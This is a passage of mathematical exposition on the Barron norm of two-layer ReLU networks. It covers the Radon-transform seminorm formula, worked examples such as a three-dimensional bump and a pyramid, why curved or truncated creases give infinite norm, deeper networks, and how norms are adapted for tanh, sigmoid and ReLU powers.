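The constant contributes |f(0)|, the second term contributes |f'(0)|, and a kink at t contributes 1 + t, which is at most 2, per unit of slope change. The Barron norm is therefore at most 2N, where N = |f(0)| + |f'(0)| + ∫|f''|. Conversely, the inner weights of any representation must account for f'' and f'(0), and the biases for f(0), so N is at most twice the Barron norm. E and Wojtowytsch conclude that a function on [0, 1] lies in the Barron space exactly when its derivative has bounded variation, meaning that the total movement of the slope is finite.

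The criterion allows corners, even infinitely many, as long as the sizes of the jumps in slope have a finite sum. It also implies that the product of two Barron functions on an interval is a Barron function. E and Wojtowytsch point out that this is false in general for functions of several inputs. On the whole line, the corresponding condition is that ∫√(1 + t²) d|f''| is finite.

For f(x) = x² on [0, 1], the second derivative is the constant 2 and f(0) = f'(0) = 0, so Taylor's formula gives the network from the first section, which attains the norm of 3.

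The sum N is a good test for finiteness and a rough guide to size. For x² it is 2, and for the mirror image (1 − x)² it is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Taylor's formula always uses right-facing neurons, and for (1 − x)² it gives a network that bounds the Barron norm by 6. The Barron norm is actually 3, the same as for x², because (1 − x)² can be built from left-facing neurons σ(t − x) with the same density 2 and no affine terms.

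*Neural network integral representations with the ReLU activation function* (Petrosyan, Dereventsov and Webster, 2020) gives a closed formula for all possible representations of a function of one variable, and solves explicitly for the one whose outer weights have the smallest total absolute value. The outer weights must be a density whose absolute value has a finite integral, so the setting excludes point masses.

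### Several inputs: the Radon transform

A ReLU neuron with d inputs bends along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. Non-parallel hyperplanes cross, so the second derivatives of f at a point combine contributions from every neuron whose hyperplane passes through that point.

Integrating the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, does not always measure the bending. The area of a hyperplane inside a ball of radius r grows like r^(d−1), so the natural quantity to use is the integral over the ball divided by r^(d−1), for large r. Savarese and colleagues found a counterexample. They add up the hat-like combination σ(w·x + 1) − 2σ(w·x) + σ(w·x − 1) over all unit vectors w. The result is a bump that fades at infinity, and its normalised Hessian integral tends to zero, although the network's outer weights have a total size of four times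 the area of the unit sphere.

The Radon transform separates the directions. For a unit vector w and a number t, Rf(w, t) is the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = t. Medical CT scanners reconstruct an image from integrals of this kind. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) showed how the reconstruction formula yields the weights of a network.

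Consider an infinite network with a density α(w, t) on neurons σ(w·x − t), where w has Euclidean length 1. The Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinate axes, turns each neuron into a thin sheet of mass on its hyperplane. Adding the sheets gives

Δf(x) = ∫ α(w, w·x) dw,

the total density of all neurons whose hyperplanes pass through x. The inversion formula from tomography then recovers α from these totals.

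To see why a neuron becomes a point mass, we can follow a single one, with direction w₀ and offset t₀.

1. The Laplacian turns it into a sheet on the hyperplane w₀·x = t₀.
2. The Radon transform integrates the sheet over every other hyperplane. A hyperplane in a different direction cuts the sheet, and shifting it does not change the size of the cut, so the result does not depend on t. A parallel hyperplane misses the sheet unless it coincides with it.
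3. Differentiating d − 1 times in t removes everything that does not depend on t. What remains sits at (w₀, t₀) and at (−w₀, −t₀), which describe the same hyperplane, with half of the mass at each.

This is a heuristic, because the cut in the second step is infinitely large for d ≥ 3. When d is even, the third step must also replace the derivative with a filter that multiplies each frequency ω in the variable t by |ω|^(d−1).

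For odd d, Ongie and colleagues obtain the formula

‖f‖_R = γ ∫∫ |∂ₜ^(d+1) Rf(w, t)| dt dw, with γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)),

provided that f and its derivative Δ^((d+1)/2) f are integrable. Two of the d + 1 derivatives come from the Laplacian and the other d − 1 from the third step. The value is the smallest possible sum of |a||w| when biases and affine terms are free. For d = 1 the hyperplanes are points, there are two directions, γ is 1/2, and the formula reduces to ∫|f''|.

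### A bump in three dimensions

The formula gives the network as well as its norm. For example, let f(x) = (1 − |x|²)² inside the unit ball of three-dimensional space and 0 outside. A plane at distance |t| < 1 from the centre cuts the ball in a disk, and the integral of f over the disk is π(1 − t²)³/3. The fourth derivative of this integral in t is 24π − 120πt² for |t| < 1, plus point masses of 16π at t = ±1, where the third derivative jumps.

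The inversion formula multiplies by −γ, which is −1/(8π²). In every direction w, the network therefore has density (3/π)(5t² − 1) for t between −1 and 1, and a point mass of −2/π at each end. At the centre of the ball the density is −3/π in every direction, and multiplying by the sphere's area, 4π, gives −12, which matches the Laplacian of f there. Integrating the absolute values gives a seminorm of about 46.3, the value that Ongie and colleagues report. They also show that shrinking a function to a ball ε times as large, without changing its height, multiplies its seminorm by 1/ε, so a bump of this shape with radius 0.1 has seminorm 463.

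The formula takes d + 1 derivatives, so the required smoothness rises with the dimension. Ongie and colleagues prove that (1 − |x|²)^k, set to zero outside the unit ball, has a finite seminorm in odd dimension d ≥ 3 exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2. The bump above therefore has an infinite seminorm when d = 5. With k = (d + 1)/2 + 2, two more than the minimum, the seminorm lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5), so it grows only quadratically with d.

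### Conditions, and what the formula leaves open

A single ReLU neuron is not integrable, so the formula above does not cover it. Ongie and colleagues handle this case with test functions. The total variation of a measure is the largest value we can get by integrating a function with values between −1 and 1 against it. They apply this to the measure in the formula, then move the Radon transform and all the derivatives from f onto the smooth test function, where they are well defined. The previous section used the same idea to bound the hat's norm from below with the functional T. The resulting seminorm equals the smallest cost for every Lipschitz function, and a function that is not Lipschitz has infinite cost. For a finite network whose neurons have their kinks on different hyperplanes, the seminorm is the sum of |a||w| over the neurons.

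*Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) defines an equivalent seminorm. The Radon transform of f is passed through the |ω|^(d−1) filter, differentiated twice in t, and multiplied by a constant, and the seminorm is the total variation of the resulting measure. This definition covers even and odd dimensions together and extends to powers of ReLU by taking more derivatives in t. It replaces the Lipschitz condition with a limit on growth, which for ReLU means that |f(x)| may grow at most linearly.

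Some condition of this kind is necessary. The function x₁² − x₂² has Laplacian zero, so a formula that starts from the Laplacian would assign it seminorm zero, although it is not affine. Both sets of conditions exclude it because it grows quadratically. Under the growth limit, the functions of seminorm zero are exactly the affine ones. Parhi and Nowak treat the affine part as a skip connection, an unpenalized direct link from input to output.

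The seminorm therefore gives no information about the affine part of f, and like its one-dimensional counterpart it doesn't change when f is shifted. The cost is harder to compute without a free linear term, even if biases remain free. Let g be the length of the average gradient of f over very large spheres. Ongie and colleagues prove that the cost without a free linear term lies between max(‖f‖_R, 2g) and ‖f‖_R + 2g. In one dimension the cost equals the lower bound, which is the formula of Savarese and colleagues, but with more inputs the cost can be larger.

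Their example is |x₁| + x₂, which has ‖f‖_R = 2 and g = 1. The lower bound is 2, but the true norm is 4. Moving weight between σ(x₁) and σ(−x₁) tilts |x₁| in the x₁ direction without changing the norm, so |x₁| + x₁ = 2σ(x₁) still has norm 2. No such shift produces a slope in the x₂ direction, so adding x₂ = σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂) increases the norm by 2.

### Explicit networks for particular functions

The Radon formula gives the density with the smallest norm, but it requires integrals over hyperplanes and many derivatives. For some classes of functions, one can write down a representing density directly, though it may not have the smallest norm. *Explicit integral representations and quantitative bounds for two-layer ReLU networks* (Lee, 2026) gives such a density for every polynomial.

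Lee reduces a polynomial f of d variables to functions of one variable by finding a second polynomial g such that f(x) is the average of g((v·x)v) over random directions v. Lee proves that exactly one such g exists for any rotationally symmetric distribution of v with finite moments. Along the line through the origin in direction v, g depends on a single number s, so Taylor's formula applies as above. For each s > 0, the outer weight of the neuron σ(v·x − s) is twice the second derivative of g along the line at s. The outer weight of the neuron σ(v·x), whose kink is at the origin, is twice the first derivative at s = 0, and the constant is f(0).

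If v is uniform on the unit sphere and f(x) = |x|², then g(x) = d|x|² and every neuron has weight 4d. On the unit disk (d = 2), the total variation is 8, and the network is the rotationally symmetric one for x₁² + x₂² from the first section.

For x₁x₂ the weights are 2d(d + 2)v₁v₂, and their total variation on the unit ball is 4(d + 2)/π, which is 5.1 for d = 2 and 130 for d = 100. But x₁x₂ is also half the difference of the squares (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and (x₁ − x₂)²/2, and building each square from neurons along its own direction gives a total variation of 4 in every dimension. The averaged network has a much larger total variation when d is large because it puts most of its weight on directions nearly orthogonal to the x₁ and x₂ axes.

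Lee notes that the direct construction can be complicated, and improves it by extending f to extra variables, applying the construction there and projecting back. The resulting error bounds do not depend explicitly on dimension or degree. They use the Fischer norm of the part of f of each degree. The square of this norm is the sum of c²·α! over the monomials, where c is the coefficient and α! is the product of the factorials of the exponents. For x₁x₂ the norm is 1 in every dimension. The bounds hold when the inputs have mean zero and light tails.

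These bounds measure neurons differently than the Barron norm does. Lee draws n neurons at random from the integral and finds the sampling distribution that minimizes the expected squared error. The error depends on the integral of the neurons' root-mean-square outputs on the data, so a neuron with large weights adds little to it if the neuron is rarely active.

Another family of explicit formulas uses the ridgelet transform, a relative of the Radon and wavelet transforms that dates from the 1990s. It computes the weight of each neuron by integrating the target against a chosen filter along that neuron's direction. *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* (Sonoda, Galimberti et al., 2026) extends it to networks whose inputs are functions, with computer-checked proofs. Each admissible filter yields a different measure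 for the same target, and each measure gives an upper bound on the norm, but the transform does not identify the smallest.

### Why the full norm is harder

Including the bias changes the one-dimensional calculation in two places. A kink at t now costs (1 + |t|) times the larger of |f''| and |D|, and a constant c costs |c|. The difference D has to supply the right end slopes as before, but it also affects the value of f at 0, and the size of that effect depends on where D sits. The norm is the minimum over all D of

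∫ (1 + |t|)·max(|f''|, |D|) + |c|,

where c is whatever constant is still missing.

Adding constants to the hat shows the effect. On the whole line the hat has norm 6. The hat plus 1 equals σ(x + 1) + σ(1 − x) − σ(x) − σ(−x), and its norm is also 6, the sum of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 from the four neurons. Turning the outer neurons to face inward raises the function by 1 without increasing the norm. Both outer neurons then face inward, so adding another 1 does increase the norm, and the hat plus 2 has norm 7.

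For the Euclidean cost, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the norm is ∫√(1 + t²) d|f''| when the affine part is not penalized. For the full norm they add a correction, the distance from a point to a convex set. The point records the end slopes and f(0), and the set contains the changes to these values that can be made by reversing the direction neurons face. This structure is right, but the printed formula allows too much reversal, so it gives the hat plus 2 the same norm as the hat. That would require a network for the hat plus 2 whose norm equals the integral. In such a network, the kinks at −1 and 1 each add at most 1 to the value at 0, and the kink at 0 adds nothing. The network therefore reaches at most 2 at x = 0, where the hat plus 2 equals 3.

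With d inputs, the neurons have to match d slopes and a constant together, and reversing a neuron changes the slope only along that neuron's direction. This difficulty disappears for functions that need no affine correction. The density of the bump in three dimensions is even, meaning that it gives (w, t) and (−w, −t) the same weight, and it reproduces the bump with no affine remainder. Ongie and colleagues prove that a measure representing a function on the whole space has a unique even part, so every network for the bump has this same even part. The two neurons on a hyperplane have equal size, so adding an odd part cannot lower the norm. If we measure w by its Euclidean length, the full norm of the bump is therefore the integral of (1 + |t|)|α|, which is about 82.7.

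Dus (2026), in *Linear Inversion and Radon Measure Representations for Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, develops this case in general. The difficulty is that the Fourier transform of the activation function can be singular. For ReLU, it blows up like 1/ρ² at frequency ρ = 0. Earlier treatments dealt with such singularities by regarding functions that differ by a polynomial as the same. Dus instead multiplies the transform by (iρ)², which corresponds to differentiating twice and leaves the constant 1 for ReLU. A closed formula, linear in f, then gives the measure with the smallest norm, so the smallest-norm network for a sum of functions is the sum of their smallest-norm networks. The norm accounts for the bias b through a weight (1 + |b|)^p.

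This approach requires the target to decay at infinity, which excludes affine functions and single neurons. For ReLU, the main representation theorem also requires d ≥ 3. Dus proves that the measure has the smallest norm only among measures that spread their mass continuously over directions, a class that contains no finite network.

The Radon formulas all apply to functions on the whole space, but data usually fill a bounded region. On an interval this changes little, because f'' inside the interval still determines the kinks there. With two inputs, the function's values on the region no longer determine the neurons there. For example, the different networks for x₁² + x₂² in the first section agree on the unit disk but not outside it. The Radon formula gives a seminorm for each of these extensions. The seminorm on the disk is the smallest value over all extensions of the function to the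 plane, so computing it still requires taking an infimum.

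## Which functions have no finite norm?

On an interval, a function has a finite Barron norm exactly when the total change in its slope is finite. With two or more inputs, it also matters where the function bends, because each ReLU neuron bends along an entire hyperplane. Integrating over infinitely many neurons can smooth out these bends, but it cannot produce a sharp crease that is curved or that stops partway along a hyperplane. A function with a sharp crease along an arc of a circle therefore has infinite norm, even if its formula is simple.

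### Creases are flat

A crease here means a set of points where the slope jumps. Suppose f is a function of two inputs with finite norm, and a signed measure μ on neurons of size 1 represents it. As we pass through a point x in direction v, the slope of the neuron σ(w·x + b) jumps by |w·v| if its kink line goes through x, and does not jump otherwise. E and Wojtowytsch prove that these jumps add up, so the slope of f jumps by

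∫ |w·v| dμ(w, b), taken over the neurons with w·x + b = 0.

So f can have a kink at x only if the neurons whose lines pass through x carry some mass. A single line may carry positive mass, as in a finite network, and f then has a crease along that line. Or the mass may be spread over many lines that all pass through x. For example, the Euclidean length |x| equals π times the average of σ(w·x) over all unit vectors w. No single line carries any mass here, but every line passes through the origin, so |x| has a kink there and nowhere else.

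Because the total mass is finite, neither can happen too often. At most ten lines can each have more than a tenth of the total mass, at most a hundred can each have more than a hundredth, and so on. We can therefore list all the lines with positive mass one after another, which means there are countably many. Once those lines are removed, the one line that two different points share has no mass, so the remaining mass through one point does not overlap with the remaining mass through another, and the same counting works for points. The kinks of f therefore lie on countably many lines and at countably many other points.

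The structure theorem of E and Wojtowytsch extends this to any number of inputs d. Every function with finite norm is a sum of countably many functions. The first has a continuous gradient, and each of the others fails to be smooth only on one flat set of dimension at most d − 1 and is constant in directions parallel to that set. With three inputs, the flat set is a plane for |x₁|, a line for √(x₁² + x₂²), and a point for |x|. The union of these flat sets can still be dense. For example, integrating an increasing function on [0, 1] that jumps at every rational number gives a function with finite norm and a kink at every rational number.

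The formula for the jump also shows that a crease must cross the whole domain at constant strength. If a line carries mass, only countably many other lines and points with mass meet it, so the jump is the same at all but countably many points of the line.

Kinks of different dimensions cannot cancel to leave a gap in a crease, although E and Wojtowytsch suggest that they can. Their example is |x₁| − √(x₁² + x₂²), whose crease along the line x₁ = 0 they say has a gap at the origin. But on that line the function equals −|x₂|, which has a kink at the origin. Their own uniqueness result for integrals of |w·x| rules out such gaps, because it implies that the jump at a point vanishes in every direction only if the mass cancels separately on each line through that point.

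### A circle, a corner and a pyramid

The distance from x to the unit circle is ||x| − 1|. At every point of the circle, the slope of this function in the outward direction jumps from −1 to 1. A line meets the circle in at most two points, so countably many lines and extra points can contain only countably many of these kinks. The circle has uncountably many points, so the norm is infinite. The same argument works for any arc that each line meets only finitely often, such as a piece of a parabola.

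Locally bounded variation of the gradient is necessary for a finite Barron norm, but with two or more inputs it is not sufficient. In *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (July 2026), Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove that the gradient of every Barron function has this property. On a ball of radius R, the total size of the second derivatives is at most the Barron norm times the area of a flat cross-section through the centre, which for two inputs is the diameter 2R. The distance to the circle has an infinite Barron norm, but the total size of its second derivatives is finite. On the disk of radius 2, the crease contributes 2 · 2π and the rest of the function 4π, for a total of about 25.

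A function with finite norm also cannot have a straight crease that stops partway. As a result, with several inputs, the product of two Barron functions need not be a Barron function. E and Wojtowytsch give the example σ(x₁)σ(x₂), which has creases along the positive halves of the two axes but not the negative halves, so its norm on the square [−1, 1]² is infinite. The maximum of three inputs also has infinite norm on the cube, because its creases are half-planes. The maximum of two inputs has finite norm because it equals x₁ + σ(x₂ − x₁).

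Ongie and colleagues give an example that a very small network with one more layer can represent. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has height 1 at the origin and is zero outside the diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). It equals

σ(1 − σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) − σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂)),

a three-layer network with four neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. As a function on the plane, its two-layer norm is infinite, because its ridges and edges all end at the corners of the diamond.

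As with the hat, whether the pyramid's norm is finite depends on the domain. On the square [−1, 1]², every crease runs from one side of the domain to another. The pyramid there equals 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| plus four neurons, σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and its three mirror images. This representation has path norm 5 + 4·3 = 17, so the pyramid's norm is at most 17. On any larger square, the ridges stop inside the domain and the norm is infinite.

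Ongie and colleagues prove their result with Fourier analysis. If a function of d inputs has a finite seminorm and its Laplacian is a finite measure, the Fourier transform of the Laplacian must shrink at least as fast as 1/|ξ|^(d−1) along every ray of frequencies ξ. The Laplacian of a piecewise linear function is concentrated on its creases. Along the ray perpendicular to one crease, that crease's contribution to the transform does not shrink, while those of creases in other directions shrink like 1/|ξ|. A piecewise linear function with bounded support therefore has infinite norm if at least one of its creases is not parallel to any other.

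They also conjecture that a continuous piecewise linear function has a finite seminorm only if a finite two-layer network represents it exactly. This follows from the properties of creases above. A piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces has creases on finitely many hyperplanes, and if its norm is finite, each crease covers its whole hyperplane at constant strength. One neuron per hyperplane then reproduces all the creases. Subtracting these neurons leaves a piecewise linear function with no creases, which is affine.

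### Changes of coordinates and growth at infinity

A smooth change of coordinates preserves most smoothness conditions, but it can make a finite Barron norm infinite. For example, if f and ψ have continuous gradients, so does f(ψ(x)), but f(ψ(x)) may have infinite norm even when f has finite norm. Let ψ be an invertible map from the input space to itself, where ψ and its inverse have continuous first derivatives. E and Wojtowytsch prove that if ψ is not affine, there is some f with finite norm for which f(ψ(x)) has infinite norm.

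The proof composes single neurons with ψ. The function σ(w·ψ(x) + b) has a crease wherever w·ψ(x) + b = 0, and this crease must be flat for every w and b. Each coordinate of ψ can therefore depend on x only through one linear combination v·x. The sum of two coordinates must also have flat level sets, which forces the coordinates to be affine. For example, the map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂ − x₁²) is smooth and has a smooth inverse, but it turns the neuron σ(x₂) into σ(x₂ − x₁²), which has a crease along a parabola.

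We also can't check for a finite norm one neighbourhood at a time. Let the domain be the plane without the half-line where x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, and let f be σ(x₂) where x₁ > 0 and 0 elsewhere. Near every point of the domain, f is either a single neuron or zero. But its norm over the whole domain is infinite, because the crease on the line x₂ = 0 exists only where x₁ > 0.

On the whole space, a finite norm also restricts how fast a function can grow. E and Wojtowytsch show that every function with finite norm is the sum of a bounded function and a positively homogeneous one. Shifting a ReLU's input by b changes its output by at most |b|, so replacing each σ(w·x + b) with σ(w·x) and integrating over the neurons gives a homogeneous function f∞ with |f(x) − f∞(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ for all x. This slightly improves their bound of 2‖f‖. The value f∞(x) is the limit of f(rx)/r as r → ∞.

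A function with finite norm therefore cannot grow without bound but more slowly than linearly, as √(1 + |x|) does. This holds only if the norm counts the biases. On the line, the slope of √(1 + |x|) changes by a total of 2, so its bias-free seminorm is 2. Bounded functions can also have infinite norm. For example, sin x has infinite norm on the line because the total change in its slope is infinite.

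### Energies that two-layer networks cannot reach

In physics and engineering, one often looks for the function that minimises an energy, a number computed from the function's values and derivatives. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch ask whether restricting the search to Barron functions raises the lowest achievable energy compared with searching over all Lipschitz functions. They give an example with one input, for functions u on the interval from 0 to 1:

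J(u) = ∫ u²/x³ dx + max ||u′| − 1|.

The first term is small only if u is very close to zero near x = 0. The second term is the largest deviation of the slope from ±1, ignoring single points such as kinks. A sawtooth with slopes ±1 whose teeth shrink towards x = 0 meets both requirements. If the teeth meet at the points 1/n, the second term is zero and the first is at most about 0.30. If they meet at n^(−α), with 0 < α ≤ 1, the energy is at most 3α³/8. This bound goes to 0 as α does, so the infimum over Lipschitz functions is 0.

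Barron functions cannot do this, because their slope has finite total variation and so approaches a limit as x falls to 0. If this limit or u(0) is nonzero, the first term is infinite. If both are zero, the slope near x = 0 is far from ±1, and the second term is at least 1. The zero function has energy exactly 1, so the infimum over Barron functions is 1.

In this example, Lipschitz and Barron functions with nearly minimal energy look alike because they are all close to zero. For a second functional, with one input, their shapes differ. The best Lipschitz functions are again fine sawtooths with values near zero, while every Barron function with finite energy behaves like u(x) = x close to the origin.

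Their third example is a thin elastic sheet over a ring-shaped region, held at height zero along both edges. Its energy is the sum of a bending term computed from the second derivatives, a stretching term that is zero where the sheet has slope 1 or −1 in the radial direction and slope 0 around the ring, and a term proportional to the length of the folds. A sheet that rises until halfway between the edges and then falls again needs one circular fold, but Barron functions can fold only along straight lines. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove that with two inputs, if a Barron function's second derivatives are square-integrable away from its folds, then every fold extends along an entire line.

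The proof compares straight folds with the best circular design along each ray from the ring's centre. Straight folds can have lower energy along a ray only if the ray crosses exactly one fold, and does so in the middle third of the ring. For the narrow rings in the theorem, every collection of lines leaves at least a seventh of the rays without such a crossing. On those rays, the energy per radian is at least 1 above that of the best circular design, and on the remaining rays it is at most 1/7 below. The total gap is therefore at least 2π(1/7 − 6/49) = 2π/49, or about 0.13. With radii 14 and 15, a fold penalty of 0.1 per unit length and a stretching weight of 40, the circular design has an energy of about 9.5. The guaranteed gap is then only about 1.3%, but adding neurons to a two-layer network cannot close it.

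Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove that there is no gap when the energy is the integral, over a bounded region, of a continuous function of the position x, the value u(x) and the gradient of u. They replace the value of a Lipschitz function at each point by an average over a small neighbourhood. The averaged functions are smooth, so Barron functions match them on the region. Their gradients never exceed the original Lipschitz constant and converge to the original gradient almost everywhere as the neighbourhood shrinks, so the energies converge too. If some Barron function has the required boundary values, the approximations can match those values exactly.

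J and the sheet's energy do not meet the conditions of this theorem, because J contains a maximum and an integrand that blows up at 0, and the sheet's energy contains second derivatives. Rounding off a fold over a width δ makes the slope change by 2 over that width, which adds about 4/δ of bending energy per unit length.

### An infinite norm does not prevent approximation

A function with infinite norm, such as the distance to the circle, can still be the limit of functions with finite norm. Any infinitely differentiable function agrees with a Barron function on any given ball. Averaging the distance over disks of radius δ gives a smooth function within δ of the original, so Barron functions can approximate the distance as closely as we like on any bounded region.

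If functions converge uniformly on a closed, bounded region to a function with infinite norm, their norms must grow without limit. This follows from a theorem in *On the Banach Spaces Associated with Multi-Layer ReLU Networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020), which states that if functions with norm at most C converge uniformly on such a region, their limit also has norm at most C.

The sawtooth with teeth meeting at 1/n shows how fast the norm can grow. Keeping its 100 largest teeth and replacing the rest by zero changes the function by less than 0.00005 everywhere. The slope of the truncated function changes by a total of 399, so its norm is at least 399. Its energy J is still above 1, although the full sawtooth has an energy of at most about 0.30. The energies differ this much because J depends on the slopes near 0.

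### What deeper networks add

The same 2020 paper constructs spaces for networks with more layers. We start with a space X of Lipschitz functions, apply the ReLU σ to every function in X with norm at most 1, and integrate the results against a signed measure. A function's norm in the new space is the smallest total variation of any measure that represents it. If X consists of the affine functions, this gives the ordinary Barron space, and if X is the Barron space, it gives a space for networks with two hidden layers. Since g = σ(g) − σ(−g), each space contains the previous one, and a function's norm at most doubles from one space to the next. All the functions in these spaces are Lipschitz.

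The second space already contains the distance to the circle on any bounded region, because |x| − 1 is a Barron function and ||x| − 1| = σ(|x| − 1) + σ(1 − |x|). It also contains the pyramid, the sheet with the circular fold, and σ(x₂ − x₁²). In general, a second hidden layer can place a crease along any level set of a Barron function.

Adding layers does not help with the sawtooth. Nakhleh and Nowak show that for ReLU, their deep variation spaces (July 2026) are equivalent to these spaces. They prove that with one input, adding layers enlarges the set of functions with norm at most 1 by at most a fixed factor, regardless of depth. Every depth therefore gives the same functions of one input as two layers, and the infimum of J stays at 1.

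With several inputs, the result applies along every straight line, so functions with a bounded deep norm cannot oscillate rapidly in any direction. Deep networks can produce sawtooths with exponentially many teeth from few neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak attribute this advantage to rescaling that compounds from layer to layer. Their norm accounts for that rescaling, so the advantage disappears under it.

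## How must the norm change when the activation function is not ReLU?

The ReLU norm multiplies each neuron's outer weight by |w| + |b|. With other activation functions, the same formula can give norm zero to functions that are not zero. For example, a neuron with the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and w = b = 0 outputs half its outer weight at every input. Since |w| + |b| = 0 for this neuron, every constant function would have norm zero.

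The ReLU norm fails for squared ReLU for a different reason. Since ReLU(nx)² = n²·ReLU(x)², a neuron with inner weight n and outer weight 1/n² equals ReLU(x)². Its contribution to the norm is n/n² = 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The same rescaling works for every neuron, so every function in the space would have norm zero.

### How fast the cost has to grow

Suppose that a neuron of size r costs φ(r) per unit of outer weight, so that

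‖f‖ = inf ∫ φ(|w| + |b|) d|μ|(w, b),

where the infimum runs over the signed measures μ that represent f. Both failures disappear if the norm limits the values of f, meaning that there is a constant C with |f(x)| ≤ C‖f‖ for every f and every input x.

A neuron with w = 0 and bias ±r is the constant function σ(±r), and its norm is at most φ(r). The norm can therefore bound a function's values only if |σ(±r)| ≤ Cφ(r) for some constant C and all r ≥ 0, so φ has to grow at least as fast as the activation function. With φ(r) = r, this condition fails for the sigmoid at r = 0 and for the square of ReLU at large r.

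If φ never decreases, the condition is also sufficient. When the coordinates of x lie between −1 and 1, |w·x + b| is at most |w| + |b|, so |σ(w·x + b)| is at most Cφ(|w| + |b|). Integrating over the neurons gives |f(x)| ≤ C‖f‖.

For ReLU^s, the function max(0, z)^s, the condition leads to φ(r) = r^s, so a neuron contributes |a|(|w| + |b|)^s to the norm. The exponent has to be exactly s. A smaller exponent fails for large neurons, as with the square of ReLU. A larger one fails for small neurons. For example, ReLU(x) equals n·ReLU(x/n), and if the contribution were |a|(|w| + |b|)², this neuron would contribute n/n² = 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. Vaishampayan and Wojtowytsch (2024), in *Solving the Poisson Equation with Dirichlet Data by Shallow ReLU^α-Networks*, call |a|(|w| + |b|)^s potentially the most natural quantity to control, and they allow s to be a fraction. They also show that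 for inputs of length up to R, the bound on |f(x)| grows by a factor of at most max(1, R)^s. For s = 0 the activation is a step function, and every neuron contributes |a|.

A Lipschitz activation function with constant L satisfies |σ(z)| ≤ |σ(0)| + L|z|, so φ(r) = 1 + r meets the growth condition with C equal to the larger of |σ(0)| and L. The norm then weights each neuron by |a|(1 + |w| + |b|). This covers the sigmoid, with C = 1/2, and tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, with C = 1. Heeringa and colleagues use powers of |w| + |b| for ReLU^s and 1 + |w| + |b| for other Lipschitz activations. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, follow the same convention. They consider these norms well defined only for Lipschitz activations, and for others they work with finite networks.

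### Where the "1 +" comes from

The "1 +" adds |a| to each neuron's contribution to the norm, so the outer weight counts even when the inner weights are small. For tanh, we can bound the values of f without the "1 +", because |tanh(z)| ≤ |z|, but then the outer weights can grow without limit without increasing the norm. For example, n·tanh(x/n) has outer weight n and inner weight 1/n, and it approaches the function x as n grows. This neuron contributes 1 for every n without the "1 +", and n + 1 with it.

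The term came from a comparison with ReLU networks. To extend known results for ReLU to other activation functions, Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, replaced each neuron with a small ReLU network that approximates σ, then computed the path norm of the larger network.

For tanh, Taylor's formula gives an exact version of this replacement:

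tanh(z) = −1 + ∫ tanh''(t)·ReLU(z − t) dt, with t running over the whole line.

Putting w·x + b in place of z turns the neuron a·tanh(w·x + b) into a constant and a family of ReLU neurons with inner weights w and biases b − t. The path norm of the result is at most

|a| + |a| ∫ |tanh''(t)|(|w| + |b| + |t|) dt.

A tanh neuron a tanh(w·x + b) can be written in terms of ReLUs using tanh(z) = −1 + ∫ tanh''(t) max(z − t, 0) dt. The slope of tanh rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the integral of |tanh''| is 2. The integral of |t||tanh''(t)| is also 2. The constant −1 adds at most |a|, so the neuron's path norm is at most |a|(3 + 2(|w| + |b|)).

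The 3 comes from the constant −1 and the biases t that we need to build tanh, and it remains even when w and b are both zero. ReLU has its only kink at 0 and needs no added constant, so the same calculation gives |a|(|w| + |b|).

Li and colleagues write the general bound as γ(σ) times the sum of |a|(1 + |w| + |b|) over the neurons, where γ(σ) depends only on the activation function and is 1 for ReLU, 1.5 for the sigmoid and 5 for tanh. Their method works only for activation functions that approach a straight line on each side, which includes the common ones but not the sine. For the sine, the Lipschitz argument above still gives φ(r) = 1 + r.

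Adding the "1 +" to the ReLU norm does not change the infimum, because rescaling a neuron can make the extra |a| as small as we like while leaving |a|(|w| + |b|) unchanged.

### Norm functions in general

Lu and Zhang define a norm function for σ as any positive, non-decreasing function φ that satisfies the growth condition |σ(z)| ≤ Cφ(|z|) for some constant C and every z. The activation function σ only has to be measurable, so it can have jumps, and it can grow arbitrarily fast if φ grows with it. For example, φ(r) = e^r is a norm function for σ(z) = e^z, which is not Lipschitz. The generalized Barron space for σ and φ consists of the functions f for which ‖f‖, as defined above with this φ, is finite.

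For every such pair, this is a Banach space. We first check that ‖f‖ is a norm. If ‖f‖ = 0, then f = 0 because |f(x)| ≤ C‖f‖. The triangle inequality holds for the same reason as for total variation.

We also have to show that every Cauchy sequence in the space (one whose members get arbitrarily close to each other) has a limit in the space. The argument transfers this property from measures to functions:

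1. Let ν be the measure we get by multiplying μ by φ(|w| + |b|) at each point. The cost of μ is the total variation of ν. Since φ(r) is at least φ(0) > 0, we can also divide by φ and recover a finite μ from every finite ν. The measures with finite cost therefore form a Banach space, because the finite signed measures do.
2. The cost of a measure limits the values of its function. If measures that represent zero converge in cost to μ, then μ also represents zero, since its function is within C times the remaining cost of zero.
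3. Given a Cauchy sequence of functions, pick a subsequence f₁, f₂, ... in which the norm of f_(k+1) − f_k is less than 2^(−k). Represent f₁ by a measure μ₁, and each difference f_(k+1) − f_k by a measure with cost less than 2^(−k).
4. The costs of these measures have a finite sum, so by step 1 the measures add up to a measure μ with finite cost. Let f be the function that μ represents. The norm of f − f_k is at most the cost of the measures we have not yet added, which goes to zero. The whole Cauchy sequence therefore converges to f.

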